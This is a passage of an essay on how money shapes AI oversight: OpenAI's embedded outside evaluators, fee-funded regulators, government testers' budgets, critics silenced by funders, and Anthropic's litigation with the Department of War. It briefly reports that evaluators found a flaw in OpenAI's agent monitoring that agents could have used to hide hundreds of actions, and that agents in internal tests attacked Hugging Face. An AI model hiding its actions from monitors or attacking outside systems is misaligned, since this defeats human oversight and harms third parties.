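| Pollution auditor, Gujarat's new rules | A central pool | A random draw | The fee was fixed in advance for everyone |
| Accounts auditor of a listed US company | The company | The audit committee | The audit committee |
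| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce sets its own spending and OpenAI decides on access |

Refusing payment removes one reason to please OpenAI, but evaluators also need access, and only OpenAI can provide it. Transluce can ask to see more as it goes along, and OpenAI decides each time. The two intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be writing up its first findings while negotiating for the access it needs next. This resembles staged funding, except that the developer is the party that can withhold the next instalment.

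Transluce has some protection. It controls what its report says and can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. If it can't settle a dispute with OpenAI's executives, it can go to the SSC, which will also receive the unredacted findings. This should give the committee expert advice that no OpenAI manager has edited, without the committee paying for it from its own budget. However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in internal tests.

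Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months and had the right to explain publicly what limited their work. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

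Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire's founders care about more than money. Even so, offending a possible buyer could cost an evaluator's staff far more than losing a year's fees.

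Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which employees they can speak to, and that each team has different terms. A company has good reasons to screen strangers before it shows them its most valuable secrets, but Altman had promised access like an employee's, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord that it and five other companies signed in September. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can make OpenAI renew the agreements when they expire.

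An earlier trial suggests that evaluators can still find serious problems under restrictive terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't reveal what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

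OpenAI invited all of these evaluators, so k is well above zero for each of them. The value of d is probably low, because a second team would need the same access to find out what the first had missed or left out. Both values put the evaluators closer to Gujarat's old rules than to its new ones. An important difference from the pollution auditors is that most of these evaluators exist because their founders worry about AI. Auditors who want to find problems may report them even if they lose future work by doing so.

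Laws that require audits won't necessarily change these incentives. For SB 315, Illinois's audit law for AI developers, the Gujarat result suggests asking who picks the auditor, who pays and whether anybody repeats the tests. If developers can shop around for auditors, the law will create a market for lenient ones. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to join a public register and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register could raise d by making complaints easier and P by giving the state a way to shame a dishonest auditor. It wouldn't lower k, because developers could still choose among registered auditors.

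A state could go further by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because only a handful of organisations can investigate a frontier model, whereas any competent laboratory can measure soot. Those organisations also specialise in different things, so a random draw might send experts on deception to inspect a company's network security. An agency would do better to match auditors to the job, at fixed fees, and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

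### Fees and taxes for regulators

Regulators get their money from taxes, fees on the companies they regulate, or both. Taxpayers are less likely than developers to want lenient safety rules, but legislators can cut a tax-funded budget every year, and developers can lobby them to do it. Fees can grow with the industry, but they make the regulator dependent on the companies it watches.

The FDA has paid for drug regulation with both government money and industry fees since 1992, when Congress let it charge companies that apply to sell new drugs. Companies had complained that reviews took too long. The FDA promised to meet deadlines in return for the fees and hired many more reviewers. In fiscal year 2026 it charged about $4.7 million for an application that included clinical data, and fees provide roughly two thirds of what it spends on regulating human drugs.

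Drug review times roughly halved during the 1990s. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients had gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting new drugs sooner. Even on extreme assumptions, they estimated that patients had lost no more than 56,000 years of life to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. On these figures, the fees did much more good than harm.

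Other researchers found safety problems that a count of withdrawals would not include. Mary Olson (2008) found that drugs with faster reviews later had more reports of serious side effects. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. FDA officials disputed that result using their own data. If the result is right, the deadlines may be more to blame than the fees, since a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines would also have had to rush.

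But the deadlines were one of the conditions of the fees. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry before each renewal. For the first decade, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring them after approval, because companies had less reason to pay for monitoring. So the industry influenced how the FDA used the money, even though no company could withhold its fee to punish a particular decision.

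Fees are much more dangerous when companies can choose their regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American banks could switch between federal regulators by changing their legal form, and their fees then went to the new regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, another large lender, provided 12% to 15% of that office's revenue. The office's examiners found serious problems at Washington Mutual year after year but rarely forced it to fix them, and in 2008 it became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office two years later.

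AI developers can't switch national regulators so easily, but a state regulator that relied on fees from two or three local companies might worry about driving them away. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's funding model is a partial solution. Congress sets the commission's budget, and the commission recovers most of the money from the companies it regulates. If one of them closes a plant, the others can make up the difference.

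### The budgets of the government testers

The government bodies that test frontier models are funded by taxes, and their budgets are tiny compared with a developer's. Congress provided up to $10 million for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in fiscal year 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million, and more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on policy or on promoting European AI. That year the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million in total for outside help with assessing the risks of advanced models. These figures date from before the attack on Hugging Face, and governments may have raised them since.

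Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Its spending in that half-year averaged more than $40 million a day. CAISI's $10 million would have paid for less than six hours of Anthropic's computing, and the British institute's annual budget for about two days.

Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a regulator doesn't need to match a developer's budget. Drug regulation is a rough guide to what might be reasonable. The FDA spends more than $2 billion a year on regulating human drugs, while the members of the main American drug industry group spend about $100 billion on research and development, so the ratio is around 2%. Two percent of Anthropic's computing bill, at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, would be at least $290 million a year,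 or 29 times CAISI's budget, before counting any other developer.

More money wouldn't guarantee better oversight. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate at which the regulator inspected some plants, with the extra inspections chosen at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly. The paper attributes this to the regulator's inspectors already knowing where to find the worst polluters, while random visits mostly found minor violations. An AI regulator would likewise get more from a few people who know where to look and can see internal models than from many people repeating standard tests on public ones.

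Still, those few people are expensive to hire because developers want them too. A fee of 0.5% on computing spending would raise at least $73 million a year from Anthropic alone, more than seven times CAISI's budget. If the agency kept the proceeds, its income would fall when a developer paused training out of caution and rise when one started a new training run. Congress could avoid this by fixing the agency's budget in advance and dividing the bill among developers, as it does for nuclear power.

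## How funders can silence critics

AI developers' critics include former employees, university researchers and small nonprofits. A regulator with a small budget relies on them to notice problems it would otherwise miss, though they can't halt a release themselves. Some critics get their salaries or grants from the companies they criticise or from people who own shares in those companies.

Suppression through funding means using someone's dependence on money to stop or change their criticism. Brackwater AI, a fictional developer, would be suppressing criticism if it ended a university group's grant because the group had published an embarrassing finding. It would not be doing so if it ended the grant because the group's experiments were badly designed, however critical the group was. Calling the finding nonsense in a press release isn't suppression either, since the group can reply and still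 pay its staff.

Brackwater would blame badly designed experiments whatever its real reason for ending the grant, so the useful test is whether it would have done the same if equally weak work had flattered the company. Private funders rarely have to answer this, because outsiders usually can't make them hand over their emails.

| Mechanism | What Brackwater might do | Evidence that would show it |
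|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or dismissal | End a grant or fire a researcher after a critical report | Messages that give the criticism as the reason, or weak but friendly work that kept its funding |
| Contractual silence | Cancel former employees' shares if they criticise the company | The contract |
| Selection | Fund only applicants who seem friendly | Critical applicants failing more often than friendly ones with equally good proposals |
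| Self-censorship | Nothing, because researchers hold back for fear of losing money | Drafts that became milder, confidential surveys, or bolder publications from people who no longer need the money |

Self-censorship is the hardest of these to detect, and even a small threat can cause it. If a researcher sees a 5% chance that publishing a finding will cost her group a $2 million grant, the expected loss is $100,000. She may decide to leave out the paragraph that reports it, and Brackwater may never learn that she wrote it.

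### Google's critics

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who ran a programme on monopolies at the Washington think tank New America, published a statement praising the fine and urging American regulators to act too. Within days New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told him that his programme had to leave.

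Kenneth Vogel reported the split in the New York Times in *Google Critic Ousted From Think Tank Funded by the Tech Giant* (2017). Google, its parent company's chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. Schmidt had told Slaughter he was unhappy with the statement. Slaughter wrote to Lynn that her decision was "in no way based on the content of your work", and later said he had failed to be open and cooperative with colleagues. Google denied any role in the split.

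In 2016, before a conference Lynn was organising, Slaughter told him in an email that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and asked him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others". She may have had good reasons to be annoyed with him, but the email is strong evidence that New America's leaders worried about losing Google's money. It isn't evidence that Google threatened to withdraw the money, though Google may not have needed to make a threat.

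Having several funders makes it harder for any one of them to close a critic down, but it may not help if the critic's managers won't risk losing a large donor. New America had many donors besides Google, but Lynn's managers weren't willing to take that risk. Access to other funders did help him afterwards, when he and his team found new backers, set up the independent Open Markets Institute and went on criticising Google.

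An employer has more power over a critic than a donor does, since it can also decide what she publishes. Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from training data. A manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions, including an explanation of the decision, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google refused them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says that Google fired her.

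Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at a day's notice or less. If so, the lateness doesn't explain much, because Google approved other late papers. The comparison doesn't address Dean's complaint about quality, or show what Google would have done about the email without the paper.

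Later that month Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review that year for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one of them. This is better evidence of suppression than Gebru's departure, because the instruction concerned the paper's tone and not its quality. Gebru's paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, partly because of how Google had handled it.

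### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

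Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have existed, that he hadn't known about it, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to cancel the equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

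OpenAI's claim that it never carried out the threat is a weak defence, because a threat can silence people without being carried out. The arrangement also cost the company very little. Employers normally have to pay for a promise of silence, but OpenAI offered people something they already owned. Nobody knows how many former employees would have spoken up about safety without the agreements, so the effect of the agreements on public knowledge can't be measured.

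Whistleblower laws now limit some contracts like these. California's SB 53 bars large frontier developers from preventing or punishing reports of a catastrophic danger by employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The law covers reports to the authorities or to managers, and gives little help to an engineer on another team who talks to a newspaper.

A ban on silence clauses would protect more people if it let employees keep any pay they had already earned, no matter what they later said, unless they disclosed genuine trade secrets. The ban would also need to protect the right to sell shares, because shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can't sell them. OpenAI could exclude former employees from the share sales it organised until it changed that policy in June 2024.

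### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out who was funding its critics. While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported. They included Encode, a group with three full-time employees, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which was closely involved in the Not For Private Gain campaign.

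OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk, a competitor, was behind the groups. That was a reasonable question about Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Musk had also donated to the Future of Life Institute, another recipient, years earlier. But Encode's Nathan Calvin said OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about SB 53, a state safety bill that Encode had helped to promote. The bill's connection to Musk's gifts to OpenAI is harder to see. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

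OpenAI didn't fund these groups, so it had no grants to withdraw, but a subpoena can also strain a critic's finances. A group with three employees has to spend money on lawyers, and donors who want to stay anonymous may stop giving if they think a large company will learn their names. It is unclear whether OpenAI intended this. A judge could protect both sides by reading a donor list in private and telling the company only whether its competitor was on it.

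### When most critics share a donor

Critics who avoid developers' money usually rely on foundations, and in AI safety the largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which once paid for a seat on OpenAI's board. The newsletter post *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that it has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. But the post also gives $336 million as the foundation's total for all causes since 2011. The two descriptions can't both be right, so the share is a rough guide at best.

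Coefficient Giving has acknowledged the problem in a post titled *AI safety and security need more funders*. Its ties to Anthropic had already given it reasons to be uncomfortable about its position. Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2025 and is married to the company's president, and Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job has affected any grant, but also found no mechanism that would prevent it.

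Particular organisations can depend on a funder much more than its 30% to 40% share across the field suggests. The Center for AI Safety got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. Redwood Research, one of the nonprofits that later examined OpenAI's monitoring, had received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy over the years. Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024.

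That fall was probably less alarming than it looks. American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so a year of high revenue can be followed by one with none. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had assets of $6.5 million, enough for more than two years at that rate. Multi-year grants protect critics because a group with two years of money in the bank can publish something its donor dislikes and still have time to find another donor. However, the group must eventually ask for a renewal, and it will presumably become more careful as that date approaches.

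Having more donors helps in a similar way. Suppose a group needs $2 million a year and each donor has a 10% chance of leaving over a critical report. A group with one donor has a 10% chance of losing everything. A group with four equal donors who decide independently has a 34% chance of losing at least one, but only a 0.01% chance of losing all four. The average loss is $200,000 either way, but the group with four donors will almost certainly survive. The benefit disappears if all four take advice from the same grantmaker and leave together.

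A critic who fails to get a grant hasn't necessarily been silenced. After Coefficient Giving declined his request for $1 million, the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform, wrote that the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Frontier developers had since released features similar to his tools, which would be a good reason to turn him down. But when a field has one large funder, an applicant it wrongly rejects has few other places to apply, so the field may lose good ideas even if the funder has no wish to suppress anything.

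A conflict of interest doesn't prove that a funder has softened anyone's conclusions. SaferAI, which scores developers' safety practices, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on projects that include the ratings. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, and it publishes its method. Anthropic may simply deserve to come first, but SaferAI would be more convincing if it published a policy on conflicts of interest.

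Funding for AI safety groups could soon become much more concentrated. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away shares worth more than $110 billion at the listing price. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety groups each year, it would exceed the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to grant in 2026. Even if the founders are open-minded donors, a group that wanted to argue for shutting Anthropic down would have to consider who else would fund its work.

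OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, already funds groups that might criticise the company. In December 2025, when many California nonprofits were still unhappy with OpenAI's restructuring, the foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American nonprofits through its People-First AI Fund. The average grant was about $195,000. Applicants needed annual budgets of between $500,000 and $10 million, so a grant of that size would equal between 2% and 39% of a year's budget.

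The grants were unrestricted, so recipients could spend the money on whatever they liked. This protects them from instructions, but they may still worry about the next grant. Someone could test whether the money has made them quieter by comparing what recipients and narrowly unsuccessful applicants said about OpenAI before and after the awards. The foundation could make this comparison possible by publishing applicants' scores.

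### Industry money in AI research

Studies of AI research have mostly measured how common industry money is. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked at AI researchers on the permanent faculty of four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from a large technology company.

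*The Elephant in the Room* (2023), by Abdalla and colleagues, examined about 78,000 publications on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Industry's presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022, and a few companies accounted for most of it.

These studies show that many academics have a reason to avoid annoying technology companies, but not that any have held back criticism. A researcher with a Google grant may criticise Google freely, and one without a grant may keep quiet because she hopes for a job there. Companies may also choose to fund people who already agree with them, in which case the money affects whose work gets done without changing anyone's opinions.

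Medicine has better evidence, because researchers can compare many trials of similar treatments. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined such comparisons and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the drug or device worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions overall. This doesn't prove suppression, since companies may sponsor trials of the drugs they expect to succeed. AI research has few equivalent comparisons, partly because researchers seldom run the same safety test on the same model with different sponsors. A central fund that paid two teams to repeat such tests could provide this evidence.

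### Anthropic v. Department of War

A government that buys from a developer can also try to punish the developer for what it says. The best-documented example is the US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of two cases about the dispute.

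American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts allowed many uses that Anthropic didn't allow ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated AI's surveillance capabilities. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

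On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

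The second order was by far the greater threat. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the government's combined actions could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the dispute. Anthropic had enough cash to refuse and go to court. The department had little trouble finding a replacement, since OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours.

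The government's lawyers argued that the department acted because it had lost trust in a supplier that insisted on limiting how the military used its product, not because of Anthropic's speech. They said it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. They pointed to a Claude model that had declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. They also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its moral views.

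On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by retaliating against it. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions and that those actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the statements, which is similar to the question about Brackwater's grant.

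Lin decided that it had failed. The department had accepted the same limits for two years while giving Anthropic a high security clearance, and nobody had called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Emil Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day after the formal designation, he told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, so he probably did not think Anthropic was a saboteur.

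Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond and had misused the law on supply chain risks. But she stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) reports that her final order removed the designation in that case, the ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic and nine agencies' instructions, but left the department free to decline Anthropic's products by lawful means.

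Anthropic lost the other case. The department had made a second designation under a different law, which Anthropic challenged in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September two of the three judges upheld the designation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law Lin considered requires a risk of sabotage by "an adversary", while this one covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even with good motives.

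The two courts disagreed more directly on free speech. The majority in Washington thought the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The difference may partly reflect what each court was judging, since an order to keep Claude out of military systems is easier to explain as a purchasing decision than a ban on selling Claude to a contractor's accounts department. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

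The second designation therefore remains in force, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In the California case, the government had 60 days from 27 August to appeal against Lin's judgment.

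### Pressure through other companies

Lin's ruling drew on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court decision. Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, claimed that after a 2018 school shooting she pressed these companies to stop doing business with it. She allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

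The court ruled that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group as harshly as they like and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten companies to punish or suppress its speech. Judges tell a threat from persuasion by considering the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company felt threatened and whether she mentioned any consequences for refusing. The NRA still got no money from Vullo, because a lower court later held that the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable.

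The rule matters for AI because the easiest way to silence a critic is often to frighten its funders. A government that wanted to punish a nonprofit could pressure its donors, its bank or the university that employs its staff. *Vullo* forbids this, at least when the critic can prove it happened. But the First Amendment restricts only the government. If an investor in Brackwater told a foundation to stop funding Brackwater's critics, the critics would have no First Amendment claim.

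### Strong funders and free critics

A funder with enough leverage to make a developer safer can usually also get it to silence a critic, because that costs the developer far less. In an earlier example, a pension fund had just enough leverage to make Brackwater spend $0.5 billion on security. If the same fund asked Brackwater to end a $1 million grant to an irritating university group, Brackwater would hardly hesitate. Limiting the fund's leverage enough to protect the grant would leave the fund far too weak to improve Brackwater's security.

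It makes more sense to limit the reasons for which a funder can use its leverage. The First Amendment does this for the US government, which may refuse to buy a model that fails a safety test but may not blacklist a developer for complaining about the test. The two courts disagreed over Anthropic, which shows how hard it can be to distinguish a legitimate purchasing decision from retaliation when a developer refuses a contract term and explains its refusal in public. Lin had unusually good evidence of motive because Trump and Hegseth had announced theirs on social media, and without those posts retaliation might have gone unproven.

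Private funders can accept similar limits by contract. If the pension fund paid Brackwater in automatic instalments from a third party's account, its threat over security would be more credible, and it couldn't withhold money because Brackwater supports an annoying critic. The fund could then enforce safety and still leave critics alone. A foundation could protect a critic in the same way, with a five-year grant that it can cancel only for fraud or a failure to do the work.

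These promises cover only the money a funder has already committed. When the account is empty or the five years are up, the funder can again refuse to pay for any reason, so critics still need other funders they can ask. They may also need enough savings to survive a dispute. Anthropic took almost a month to get a temporary court order against the government and six months to get a final one, and few of the nonprofits that criticise AI developers could pay lawyers for that long.
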